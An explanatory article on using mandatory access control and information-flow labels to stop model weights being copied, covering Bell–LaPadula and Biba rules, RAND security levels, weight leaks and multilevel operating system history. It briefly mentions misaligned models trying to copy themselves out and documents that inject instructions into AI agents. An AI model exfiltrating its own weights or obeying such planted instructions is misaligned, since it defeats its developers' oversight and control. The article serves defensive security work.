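# Mandatory access control and information-flow labels against copying model weights

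## Why permission to read model weights is also permission to copy them

Under mandatory access control, an organisation sets the rules for access to data centrally and the system enforces them on every program, so users cannot waive them. It developed in the 1970s, when the United States military wanted computers that could hold both secret and unclassified files. In its classic form, the system puts a security label on each file and running program, and compares the labels before it lets data move. The same method can govern model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

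Anyone who has the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power to generate answers at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

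### The programs that read weights

Model weights are stored as ordinary files, which take up terabytes for a frontier model. A training job reads them and periodically writes a new copy, called a checkpoint. An inference server loads them into memory before answering users' prompts. Researchers open them to fine-tune a model or study its internals, and an AI agent that runs experiments for a researcher may have the same permissions as the researcher. Some copies are on other companies' machines, because a developer may let a customer run the model on the customer's own premises.

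Much of this work does not need the weight file itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, lists four jobs that do: training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, which is research into the computations inside a model. The standard would confine those jobs to isolated network segments called weight enclaves. Experiments written by AI models would run outside them.

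In practice, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights (Thiergart, 2025). Some experts interviewed by RAND held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The number of people with access understates the exposure, because each person's permission extends to every program that person starts.

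### How a read becomes a copy

Ordinary file permissions are a form of discretionary access control, which means that a user who has access to data may decide to pass it on. The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s defined the term by that property. *Access Control Models*, a set of university lectures by Nita-Rotaru, reproduces the wording, which says that a subject with a permission is "capable of passing that permission (directly or indirectly) to any other subject". A subject is an active program working for some user, and an object is a store of data such as a file.

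An access matrix has a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. Nita-Rotaru's example has two users and two files. Let F hold the weights and G be a scratch file.

| | File F (weights) | File G (scratch) |
|---|---|---|
| User A | read, write | write |
| User B | nothing | read |

B has no right to F. The contents of F can reach B all the same:

1. A starts a program, which Nita-Rotaru calls Goodies. The operating system gives the new process A's identity and all of A's rights.
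2. The process opens F for reading. The system finds "read" in A's row and permits it.
3. The process writes what it has read into G. A's row contains "write" for G, so the system permits that too.
4. B opens G, as B has always been free to do.

Every check gave the correct answer. The cell for B and F is still empty, and B has the weights.

The argument extends to any number of files. Draw an arrow from file X to file Y whenever at least one subject may read X and write Y, and let R(X) be the set of subjects that may read X. The real audience of the weights is then

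Audience(F) = the union of R(X) over F itself and every file X that a chain of arrows connects to F.

Suppose three engineers may read a checkpoint, and one of them may also write to a project folder open to 400 employees. An access review of the checkpoint would list only the three engineers, but because one of them can copy it into the folder, at least 400 people could read it. The number is higher if any of the 400 can write to a folder that more people can read. An assessor can compute this number from a snapshot of the permissions, and should ask for it alongside the usual list of authorised users. It is a lower bound because it leaves out covert channels, which carry data through mechanisms not meant for communication, such as timing.

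A snapshot of the permissions also goes out of date, because under discretionary control owners keep changing them. An assessor wants to know whether any future sequence of changes could give an outsider the right to read F. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer this for every access-matrix system. In their model, a system consists of a matrix and a set of commands, each of which checks for certain rights in certain cells and, if it finds them, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that such commands can simulate any computer program, using the matrix cells as memory, so that the right leaks exactly when the program halts. Since no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts, none can decide in general whether a right will leak.

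The theorem covers the general case, but it does not apply to many particular systems. An algorithm exists if every command makes only one elementary change, or if no command can create new subjects or objects, although it may be slow. A designer who wants a definite answer therefore has to restrict how permissions can change. The theorem also concerns only the spread of rights, so it does not cover copying like that done by Goodies, which moved the data without changing any cell of the access matrix.

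### Who makes the copy

A dishonest user can copy weights with the same tools the job requires. The operating system cannot distinguish this from legitimate work, because the user, the program and the permissions are the same in both cases.

A deceived user runs a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful but also does something the user doesn't know about. Goodies is an example. In a machine-learning company, the Trojan horse would probably arrive in something ordinary, such as a software package, a colleague's notebook, or a script that converts checkpoints between formats. The user has done nothing wrong and may never find out what happened.

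A service can be compromised without any mistake by the person who started it. When an attacker exploits a bug in an inference server, the server carries out the attacker's instructions with its own rights, which include reading the weights. Similarly, a document processed by an AI agent can contain instructions meant to redirect it. The model itself may also be a threat, and Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat. Their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models because they consider such measures to largely overlap with defences against hostile states.

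Nita-Rotaru places the weakness in how the system enforces owners' decisions about who may use their files, not in letting owners decide. The system attributes every request to the user who started the program, which is accurate only if the program is honest and free of bugs. If the program is a Trojan horse, the request really comes from whoever supplied the program. If an attacker has exploited a bug, it comes from whoever supplied the input. Nita-Rotaru's remedy is to make the system track those other parties as well. This would help a deceived user or a compromised server, but it would do nothing about a dishonest engineer, whose requests the system already attributes correctly.

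### Rules the reader cannot waive

Mandatory access control takes the decision away from the reader. Suppose an administrator labels F as weights and sets a rule, known as the star-property, that a program able to read data with that label may write only to places whose label is at least as restrictive. Goodies can still read F, but its write to G now fails even though A's row in the matrix permits it, whether A was deceived, dishonest or inattentive.

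The rule restricts programs, not people. Designers of military systems assumed that a cleared officer would not recite secrets to a stranger, and no operating system could have stopped one who did. This gap is narrower for weights than for documents. RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", but nobody memorises a terabyte of numbers. A thief needs a machine to carry the weights, and mandatory rules do control machines.

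Such a rule is only as reliable as the component that enforces it. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called this component the reference monitor and set three requirements for it. It must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. An assessor can check these requirements by listing every route by which a checkpoint's bytes can leave storage and confirming that the monitor covers it, finding out who can edit the policy or switch it off, and asking who has verified the code. Ordinary Linux servers fall furthest short on the size requirement, because their access checks run inside a kernel of many millions of lines, and a flaw almost anywhere in it can defeat them.

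The catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute, also distinguishes reading information from moving it. Control AC-4, information flow enforcement, governs "where information can travel within a system and between systems", which NIST expressly contrasts with who may access the information. Password rules, multifactor authentication and short access lists all control who has access, so a company can have all of them in good order and still not meet AC-4.

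A claim to have implemented AC-4 is also weak evidence that weights are protected from copying, because NIST leaves each organisation to define its own flow policy. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce the control in their draft, but their policy covers incoming data. It holds external material in a staging area until the material passes screening for poisoned or adversarial content. To keep weights from leaving, they instead rely on a physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth. Someone reviewing a developer's controls should therefore ask which flows its AC-4 policy covers, and in which direction.

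### Two copies by authorised readers

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later a download link for the weights appeared on the forum 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the source, but the approved researchers already had the files, so the simplest explanation is that one of them passed the weights on. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing press reports on LLaMA and on the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the company's model.

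Labels on Meta's own servers would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta had already allowed the weights to be copied to machines it did not run. An administrator can enforce mandatory access control only on systems under their authority. A developer that lets customers host a model on their own premises has the same problem and has to address it before handing over the weights.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, used the access his job gave him to copy confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers from inside its own network. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google limited the relevant files to employees who needed them for their work, required two-factor authentication, and ran a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers. Ding nevertheless uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud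 account between May 2022 and May 2023. He had pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which the indictment says helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023 and found the earlier ones only at the end of that month, about 19 months after they began.

The files described chips, networking and cluster software, and none contained weights. The case is still relevant to weights because Google's controls mostly determined who could open a file and recorded what happened next. A label would have had to follow the text from the source document into the note and then into the PDF. A defender can test in an afternoon whether a label survives a change of program and format, on the laptops that staff use.

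A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

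### RAND's security levels and where developers stand

People now grade the protection of model weights on a scale from RAND's study. Each of its five security levels is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and comes with a benchmark list of measures.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and an access log |
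| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Storage on servers only; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading state-level groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network |

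RAND's security scale first covers people authorised to read the weights at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, gives the clearest published grade for 2026, placing frontier companies at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credits Anthropic with some steps towards SL4, namely allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outbound network bandwidth, though SL4 calls for hardware to enforce that limit. The grade is one outsider's judgement, and the essay does not go through RAND's benchmark measure by measure. The grade is also in tension with the lapses at Anthropic that the essay cites as evidence of a low baseline. In one of them, in April 2026, unauthorised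 users reached the Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor.

Other estimates are lower. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind. This was a personal estimate because the companies do not publish the information. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that one company is slightly above SL2 and accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2. RAND's benchmark for SL2 already requires developers to store weights exclusively on servers, so a company with a checkpoint on even one researcher's laptop, as in Thiergart's talk, falls short of SL2 on that measure, regardless of its other security measures.

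## Writing the labels and the flow rules

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the US research contractor MITRE, wrote the mandatory rules that most later systems build on. The US Air Force feared that time-sharing computers, which serve many users at once, would leak classified data through bugs and accidents, and it wanted a way to prove that a given machine would not. The Bell–LaPadula model treats a computer as moving between states, each of which records who currently has access to what, and defines which states are secure. To apply the model to weights, a developer has to choose the labels, attach them to data and programs, and decide which programs to exempt.

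### The Bell–LaPadula rules

A security label has two parts. The level is a position on a single scale, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. The categories are a set of projects or topics, which may be empty. One label dominates another, written ≥, when its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

(level 1, C1) ≥ (level 2, C2) exactly when level 1 ≥ level 2 and C1 ⊇ C2.

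Sometimes neither of two labels dominates the other. In an example from Sandhu's 1993 survey, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, a person cleared for top secret with category A cannot read a document marked secret with category B, because the clearance lacks category B.

Each object has one label, its classification. A subject has a clearance, which marks the most sensitive data it may ever read, and a current level, which is the label it is working under now. Despite its name, the current level includes categories, and the clearance must dominate it. An officer cleared for top secret can therefore log in as unclassified to write an unclassified memo.

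Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the rules in standard mathematical notation. Rushby left out the discretionary property, which Purdue University's *The Bell LaPadula Model*, a set of lecture slides, includes. Write clear(s) for a subject's clearance, cur(s) for its current level and L(o) for an object's label. A state is secure if it has all three of these properties:

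- **Simple security property:** s can read o only if clear(s) ≥ L(o).
- **Star-property:** unless s is a trusted subject, s can read o only if cur(s) ≥ L(o), and can write o only if L(o) ≥ cur(s).
- **Discretionary property:** the access matrix permits every access that s has.

The discretionary property keeps ordinary file permissions as a further check, so an owner can narrow access but cannot widen it beyond what the labels allow. "Write" here means adding data without reading any, as when a program appends to a log. A program that both reads and writes a file must pass both the read and write tests, so its current level must equal the file's label.

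The star-property deals with the copying described earlier. Suppose an untrusted program can read the weights F and write a file G at the same time. Then L(G) ≥ cur(s) and cur(s) ≥ L(F), so L(G) ≥ L(F). The same holds for every arrow in a chain of files, so labels never fall along the chain. Everyone in Audience(F) therefore has a clearance that dominates the label of the weights. An engineer's program can no longer copy a checkpoint into a folder open to 400 uncleared colleagues. This argument assumes that no trusted subject moves the data and that no label changes, both of which need checking.

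### Why two labels need a least upper bound

Programs often combine data from several sources, and the system needs a label for the result. Dorothy Denning set out general conditions for this in 1976. As Sandhu presents them, a flow policy consists of a set of labels, a relation that states which labels data may flow between, and a join operation that gives the label for combined data. Denning's conditions are:

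1. The set of labels is finite.
2. The flow relation is a partial order. Data can always flow to its own label. If it can flow from A to B and from B to C, it can flow from A to C. Two different labels cannot each flow to the other, since they would then be duplicates.
3. There is a lowest label, for public data, from which data can flow anywhere.
4. Every two labels have a least upper bound, and the join gives it.

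Labels that meet these conditions form a lattice. The join matters when information is combined. Suppose a researcher merges the weights of two models, Alder and Birch, which each have their own category. The merged checkpoint contains information from both, so its label must dominate both models' labels. If no such label exists, the system must either refuse the merge or give the result a label that is too low.

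The label on combined data also has to be the *least* label that covers both sources. Suppose an administrator had defined only the category sets {A}, {B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. Data combined from {A} and {B} could go under either of the larger sets. Each would shut out people entitled to both sources, and the system would have no basis for choosing between them. Adding the missing label {A, B} solves the problem, and Sandhu notes that an administrator can always repair a partial order this way.

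The join of two labels has the higher of their levels and the union of their categories. The number of possible labels grows quickly, because n categories can form 2ⁿ sets. Four levels and a separate category for each of ten models give 4,096 labels. Few are needed in practice. Sandhu describes a lattice based on military practice, with four levels and eight categories, that used only 21 of the 1,024 possible labels. A developer can list the labels it expects to use, compute the join of every pair, and add any that are missing. Repeated joins push data towards the most restrictive labels, which becomes a serious problem once models are made from other models.

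### A worked example with four levels

In this example, the developer uses four levels, from lowest to highest: Public, Internal, Confidential and Weights. Published papers are Public, staff documents are Internal, and training data and unreleased results are Confidential. Checkpoints have the level Weights and the category of their model, so a checkpoint of the Alder model has the label (Weights, {Alder}). Empty braces mean no category.

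The table assumes that every user has the necessary clearance and file permissions, so only the star-property can block an operation. A job can read an object only if the job's current level dominates the object's label, and can write to it only if the object's label dominates the job's current level.

| Job and current level | Operation | Dominance test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job (Weights, {Alder}) | Read training data (Confidential, {}) | Weights ≥ Confidential; {Alder} ⊇ {} | Allowed |
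| Training job (Weights, {Alder}) | Write checkpoint (Weights, {Alder}) | Labels are equal | Allowed |
| Log writer (Weights, {Alder}) | Write to staff dashboard (Internal, {Alder}) | Internal ≥ Weights is false | Refused |
| Log writer (Weights, {Alder}) | Write to restricted log (Weights, {Alder}) | Labels are equal | Allowed |
| Evaluation job (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) | Read Birch checkpoint (Weights, {Birch}) | Levels are equal; {Alder, Birch} ⊇ {Birch} | Allowed |
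| Evaluation job (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) | Write scores to Alder folder (Weights, {Alder}) | {Alder} ⊇ {Alder, Birch} is false | Refused |
| Evaluation job (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) | Write scores to joint folder (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) | Labels are equal | Allowed |
| Upload (Weights, {Alder}) | Read Alder checkpoint (Weights, {Alder}) | Labels are equal | Allowed |
| Upload (Weights, {Alder}) | Write to outside cloud storage (Public, {}) | Public ≥ Weights is false | Refused |
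| Upload (Public, {}) | Write to outside cloud storage (Public, {}) | Labels are equal | Allowed |
| Upload (Public, {}) | Read Alder checkpoint (Weights, {Alder}) | Public ≥ Weights is false | Refused |

The upload fails whichever label its process starts with. A process at the Weights level can read the checkpoint but cannot send it, and a process at the Public level, which is allowed to send files, cannot read the checkpoint.

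The log writer's failure will annoy people more, because the dashboard may need only a few numbers an hour on training progress. The system compares labels without examining the data being written, so it cannot distinguish a training loss from a piece of the weights encoded as one. Sandhu reasons that a designer who doesn't know what a program does must assume that everything it reads may flow into everything it writes. The rule therefore refuses some harmless writes. Purdue University gives a similar example of a file that has a low label but that only its cleared author may open. Copying secrets into it violates the star-property, although nothing leaks until someone without clearance reads the file.

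The developer could let cleared staff read the restricted log, or install a small exempt program that passes on a fixed set of numbers at a fixed rate. The evaluation could avoid most of the difficulty by running outside the weight enclave at (Confidential, {Alder, Birch}), sending prompts to an inference server and scoring the answers without opening a checkpoint. The server would then have to be exempt, like any server that answers the public, because it reads weights and writes text to a lower label.

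### What the rules leave open

The star-property allows copying between two places with the same label. Sandhu illustrates this with a user whose Trojan horse copies a colleague's secret file into another file. The labels defeat the Trojan horse if the user is cleared only for unclassified data, but not if the user is cleared for secret data. At the AI developer, a training cluster, a backup server and a researcher's laptop might all have the label (Weights, {Alder}), and the rules would let a checkpoint move among them. An assessor should list every storage device and network destination whose label dominates that of the weights, and ask why each one needs that label. A category for each site would shorten the list, because a store marked {Alder, Site 2} does not dominate one marked {Alder, Site 1}. Transfers between sites would then need an exempt program or an approved change of label.

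The star-property restricts only programs, so a cleared employee can still retype or photograph what is on a screen. The weights are too large to copy this way. A screen with 5,000 hexadecimal digits shows 2,500 bytes, so a terabyte would take 400 million photographs. But a single photograph can capture an encryption key or the settings of a training run. A key that unlocks a checkpoint therefore needs at least the checkpoint's label, and preferably a system that never displays the key. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras and wireless devices from the rooms where computers process protected material, which limits photography but doesn't stop people from memorizing what they see or writing it down.

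Trusted subjects are the largest exception. In Rushby's notation, they are a set of subjects to which the star-property does not apply. Their clearance still limits what they can read, but they can write what they have read to any label. A proof that the system meets the Bell–LaPadula rules therefore does not show whether an exempt program releases only what it should. The inference server and the log filter in the example each need a separate review of what they can read, where they can write, and how much data they can release and in what format. Neither should run user-supplied code.

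Exempt programs are hard to avoid because some legitimate flows do not fit a lattice. A developer may want data to pass from the Weights level to a filter and from the filter to the Internal level, but never directly from Weights to Internal. Denning's second condition would also allow the direct flow. Sandhu notes that designers usually handle such cases outside the lattice with type enforcement, which can require data to pass through a particular program. SELinux, a security system for Linux, uses this method.

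The review of an exempt program has to consider that the labels on its files may change while it runs. Rushby describes a flaw that T. Taylor found in 1984. An exempt program is copying between two files with the same label when another program raises the label of the source file and adds more sensitive material to it. The exempt program, written for files of equal sensitivity, then copies the new material into the file with the lower label. The system can prevent this by refusing to relabel any file that a program has open.

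### The Basic Security Theorem and System Z

Bell and LaPadula proved by induction that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every operation takes it from one secure state to another. This Basic Security Theorem lets a designer check each operation separately, without considering every possible history of the machine. Bell and LaPadula contrasted this with preventing deadlock, where programs block one another forever, because a step that looks harmless can still lead to deadlock later.

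Rushby points out that the induction works for any property of a state that a system can check. John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed this by reversing the star-property so that programs could move data only from higher labels to lower ones. Essentially the same theorem holds for that system, which no one would call secure. The theorem is therefore not evidence that Bell and LaPadula chose the right definition of security.

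In 1987 McLean strengthened the objection with an imaginary computer called System Z, which satisfies the original definition of security. Whenever a subject asks for access to an object, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest label and grants the request. All the labels are then equal, so every dominance test succeeds and the new state is secure under that definition, even though anyone can read anything.

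Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, replied that the criticism confused two meanings of "model" and contained errors of reasoning. In science and engineering, a model is an abstraction that helps people think about a problem, while in logic it is anything that satisfies a set of axioms. System Z is a serious counterexample if the rules are axioms that define security, but much less so if they are a tool for engineers who also use judgement. Bell also argued that the model did not permit System Z's relabelling. McLean answered that nothing in the definition excluded it.

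Rushby's account, written before System Z, partly supports each of them. Bell and LaPadula supplied a rule for changing an object's label, and one of its conditions forbids untrusted subjects from lowering a label. Rushby calls this condition "utterly essential" to any real security, but shows that the rule would still meet their formal definition of security without it. Bell's example rules therefore exclude System Z's downgrading, although the definition allows it. An assessor who receives a proof that a system satisfies Bell–LaPadula should ask which operations can change labels and what limits those operations.

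### Strong and weak tranquillity

The usual remedy is a separate requirement called tranquillity. Its strong form forbids label changes while the system is running, and its weak form allows only changes that don't break the security policy.

The requirement has to cover subjects as well as files. Slides from Purdue University describe a program that reads a high file, closes it, lowers its own current level, and then writes to a low file. Each state passes the tests because the program never has both files open at once. The data still leaks because what the program read stays in memory after it closes the file. To prevent this, the slides propose forbidding a program from changing its current level at all, or from lowering it below the highest level it has read.

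Weak tranquillity allows a program to start with a low label and rise as it opens more sensitive files. A researcher's notebook might start at Internal and move to (Weights, {Alder}) when it opens a checkpoint. The system would then have to cut off its access to any Internal file it was writing, possibly mid-task, and few ordinary programs are built to handle that. Strong tranquillity is simpler for training and evaluation jobs, because their inputs are usually known in advance. The scheduler can start each job with a fixed label and require a new job for a different label.

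Even raising a file's label can leak a little information. If a secret program raises an unclassified file to secret, unclassified programs will detect that the file has disappeared, and a Trojan horse could use these disappearances to send signals. Sandhu therefore regards an upgrade as safe only when the program making it is running at the file's old label. An administrator can enforce that condition and record every label change.

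### Writing upward, and Biba's rules for integrity

The star-property allows a program to write to a label above its own, because the rules exist to keep secrets from spreading and moving public data into a secret file reveals nothing. Upward writing lets an audit log accept entries from every program in the company while only a few administrators can read it. The weight enclave also needs it, since new code and training data have to come from somewhere less restricted.

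The drawback is that an Internal program could damage a checkpoint it is not allowed to read. Some systems avoid this with a stricter star-property, under which a program may write only at exactly its own level. The Internal program then cannot overwrite the checkpoint directly, but the training job can still read down and load a package from the internet. Any malicious code in that package would run inside the job that handles the weights. The star-property blocks the code's ordinary writes to lower labels, but the code can still corrupt a model, try covert channels, or attack a trusted subject.

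Kenneth Biba proposed rules for this in 1975. They use a separate integrity label, which marks how far people can rely on data or a program. Write I(s) and I(o) for the integrity labels of a subject and an object. Then:

- s can read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
- s can write o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

Biba's rules reverse the direction of the Bell–LaPadula tests, so unreliable material cannot flow into anything people rely on. Suppose the developer has two integrity levels, Signed and Unreviewed, and runs its training job as Signed. The secrecy rules would let the job read a Public package from the internet, but Biba's rules forbid it because the package is Unreviewed, and Unreviewed does not dominate Signed. They also stop an Unreviewed program from overwriting a Signed checkpoint, whatever their secrecy labels.

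Confidentiality and integrity need separate labels. If one label served for both, a program could read or write only objects with exactly its own label, and nothing could move between labels. With separate labels, an access must pass both sets of tests. Sandhu shows that turning the integrity scale upside down merges the two lattices into one, so a system built for Bell–LaPadula can enforce Biba's rules too. Steven Lipner designed such a combination for an ordinary data-processing department. It allowed 192 labels. Lipner used only nine, but still had to let system-control programs write down.

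Thiergart and colleagues set requirements for code entering a weight enclave that have an effect similar to Biba's labels, though they do not use those labels. They allow only tested and cryptographically signed code to run there, and they prohibit interactive coding. In Biba's terms, whoever signs the code acts as a trusted subject and raises its integrity label. Training data is harder to handle because most of it comes from outside and the training job has to read it. The screening of external data in their draft also amounts to raising its integrity label, but they concede that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. A Signed label on a data set therefore deserves less confidence than the same label on a short, reviewed program.

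### SenL grades people

The SL5 Task Force, the group behind that draft standard, has published a scheme of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with obligations that increase with the level. Under the draft, an organisation assigns a level to every position based on its access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", which are models the organisation has decided need SL5 protection.

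| Level | What the draft standard specifies |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access; standard non-disclosure agreement; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Standard non-disclosure agreement and consent to monitoring, as at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references; notice of travel; acknowledgement of two-person approval |
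| SenL-5 | Custodians of weights; interviews as at SenL-4; restrictions after leaving; new screening every 13 months |

All five levels require a background disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and they must do so in pairs. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on weights. According to the draft, private vetting is inherently limited and may need government help.

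In Bell–LaPadula terms, these levels are clearances. The draft does not apply them to files or running programs. The closest it comes to labeling data is designating a model as covered, which is a yes-or-no decision.

In a January 2026 forum comment, luiscosio described SenL differently, as a "practical clearance system for AI assets". The commenter reports having helped with SenL, and the username matches Luis Cosio, a co-author of the draft. In this description, a lab labels weights, training data, evaluation sets and other assets by sensitivity, and ties each label to rules on who can access an asset and where it can run, so SenL would cover objects as well as people. The draft standard is the more formal source. It grades only positions and the people in them, and leaves the detailed definitions of the tiers to a separate framework document. A developer that adopts the levels as the draft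 presents them still has to label its checkpoints, logs and storage, give each job a current level, and decide which categories each SenL-5 custodian may read.

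## Learning from the record of multilevel operating systems

A developer that wants Bell–LaPadula rules on its machines could build on an operating system that already enforces them. Since the 1970s, vendors have offered such multilevel systems, which hold data of several classifications and serve users with different clearances. Few customers bought them, and fewer used the labels. Steven Lipner, who took part in the early Air Force work and later ran, and cancelled, a multilevel project at Digital Equipment Corporation, traces the US government's attempt to create a market for these systems in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He judges that the attempt's costs outweighed its benefits. A few systems did work, in settings that an AI developer can compare with its own.

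### Multics at the Air Force Data Services Center

Two Air Force organisations wanted multilevel computers around 1970. The Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, with an occasional classified mission, and wanted to handle both on computers that people without clearances also used. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers cleared for Secret to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. The Center's requirement was easier to meet, because a leak there would reach only people the government had already vetted.

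The Center bought Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT had developed with industry and Honeywell sold. Honeywell added the Access Isolation Mechanism (AIM), which labelled users and data and enforced both the simple security property and the star-property. Peter Neumann, one of the designers of Multics, writes in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024) that AIM supported eight levels and 18 categories and slowed the system surprisingly little. Van Vleck recounts in *B2 Security Evaluation* that the Center eventually installed six Multics machines. Only two held data of more than one classification, and everyone who used the classified systems had a clearance. Lipner cites informal reports that mandatory controls were useful there.

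The Air Force wanted an ordinary commercial product, so Honeywell included the same mechanism, AIM, in every copy of Multics. By default, all data and all users had the lowest label, SYSTEM_LOW. For customers who kept those settings, the mandatory rules refused nothing, as in System Z. Someone buying a labelled system today can ask the vendor's reference customers how many different labels they use, and to see a recent log of refused operations.

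The National Security Agency (NSA) used mandatory access labels on Dockmaster, its Multics machine for people evaluating commercial products. Categories kept each vendor's confidential data separate, but a manager overseeing several evaluations needed several login sessions. NSA staff added a category called extend_high that included all the others, and changed the discussion software so that users with extend_high could read every forum at once. Neumann calls this a terrible compromise. It looks less serious under the Bell–LaPadula rules, which allow a subject to read anything its label dominates. The practical danger was that the theft of one manager's account would expose every vendor's secrets.

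### The Orange Book classes

In the late 1970s the Defense Department stopped trying to commission secure operating systems and decided to grade commercial ones. A new centre at the NSA published the criteria in August 1983, and they became known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. Each class added requirements to the one below it, and class D was for products with minimal protection. The counts in this table come from Lipner.

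| Class | Main additions | Evaluations by 1990 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | File permissions that owners control | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records; erasing old data before reusing storage | 12 | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 4 | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy; mandatory control over all subjects and objects; a search for covert channels | 2 | 6 |
| B3 | A simpler trusted core, without functions irrelevant to security | 0 | 5 |
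| A1 | A formal specification, shown to be consistent with the security model | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 20 | 76 |

The centre expected vendors to pass C2 quickly, add labels, then move on to the higher classes. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. The third product evaluated at that level was for local networks.

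The later figures are inflated because they count a product again each time a new version passes evaluation. Twelve of the 56 evaluations after 1990 were at B2 or above, but these included several versions of SCOMP and two of a secure variant of the Xenix operating system. Lipner found that no vendor started a new system aimed at those classes in this period. Government policy had also shifted demand towards C2, which does not require labels. A 1987 rule required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92".

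### What the Multics evaluation found

The evaluation of Multics, which began in December 1982, shows what a B2 rating meant in practice. In 1984 the evaluators listed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. About three quarters of the confirmed flaws could not be exploited, but five of the others would have let a logged-in user take over the whole system, including its labels. Olin Sibert, a member of the team, had been confident that the team would find nothing serious. According to Van Vleck, all the flaws were mistakes in programming rather than design.

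Honeywell fixed the important ones, and Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985. The final report came out in June 1986. Bull, which had taken over the product, cancelled Multics that same month, so customers who had waited for the report could not buy the system.

The most privileged part of Multics had about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, with another 10,000 in trusted programs outside it. The Linux kernel is far larger, so a developer that adds labels to Linux should expect more mistakes of this kind.

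### SCOMP, the VAX kernel and labelled workstations

SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, was a Honeywell minicomputer with added hardware that checked memory access. Its operating system, STOP, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines and a similar amount of trusted code outside it. SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history based partly on interviews, reports that Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3. Honeywell stopped the formal proofs and aimed for B3.

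STOP outlived the original machine, and the defence company BAE Systems was still selling a version for Intel hardware in 2010. STOP's best-known use was in guards, which inspect data passing between networks of different sensitivity. That job suits a multilevel system because a guard does one thing and its few programs rarely change.

Digital began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. The kernel ran a separate virtual machine for each label, so a user could work in a Secret session and an Unclassified one and switch between them with a few keystrokes. Digital's developers used the system for about a year and a half. In a note for Neumann's report, Lipner recalls that using it was acceptable, except where people constantly had to downgrade information and confirm that they meant to.

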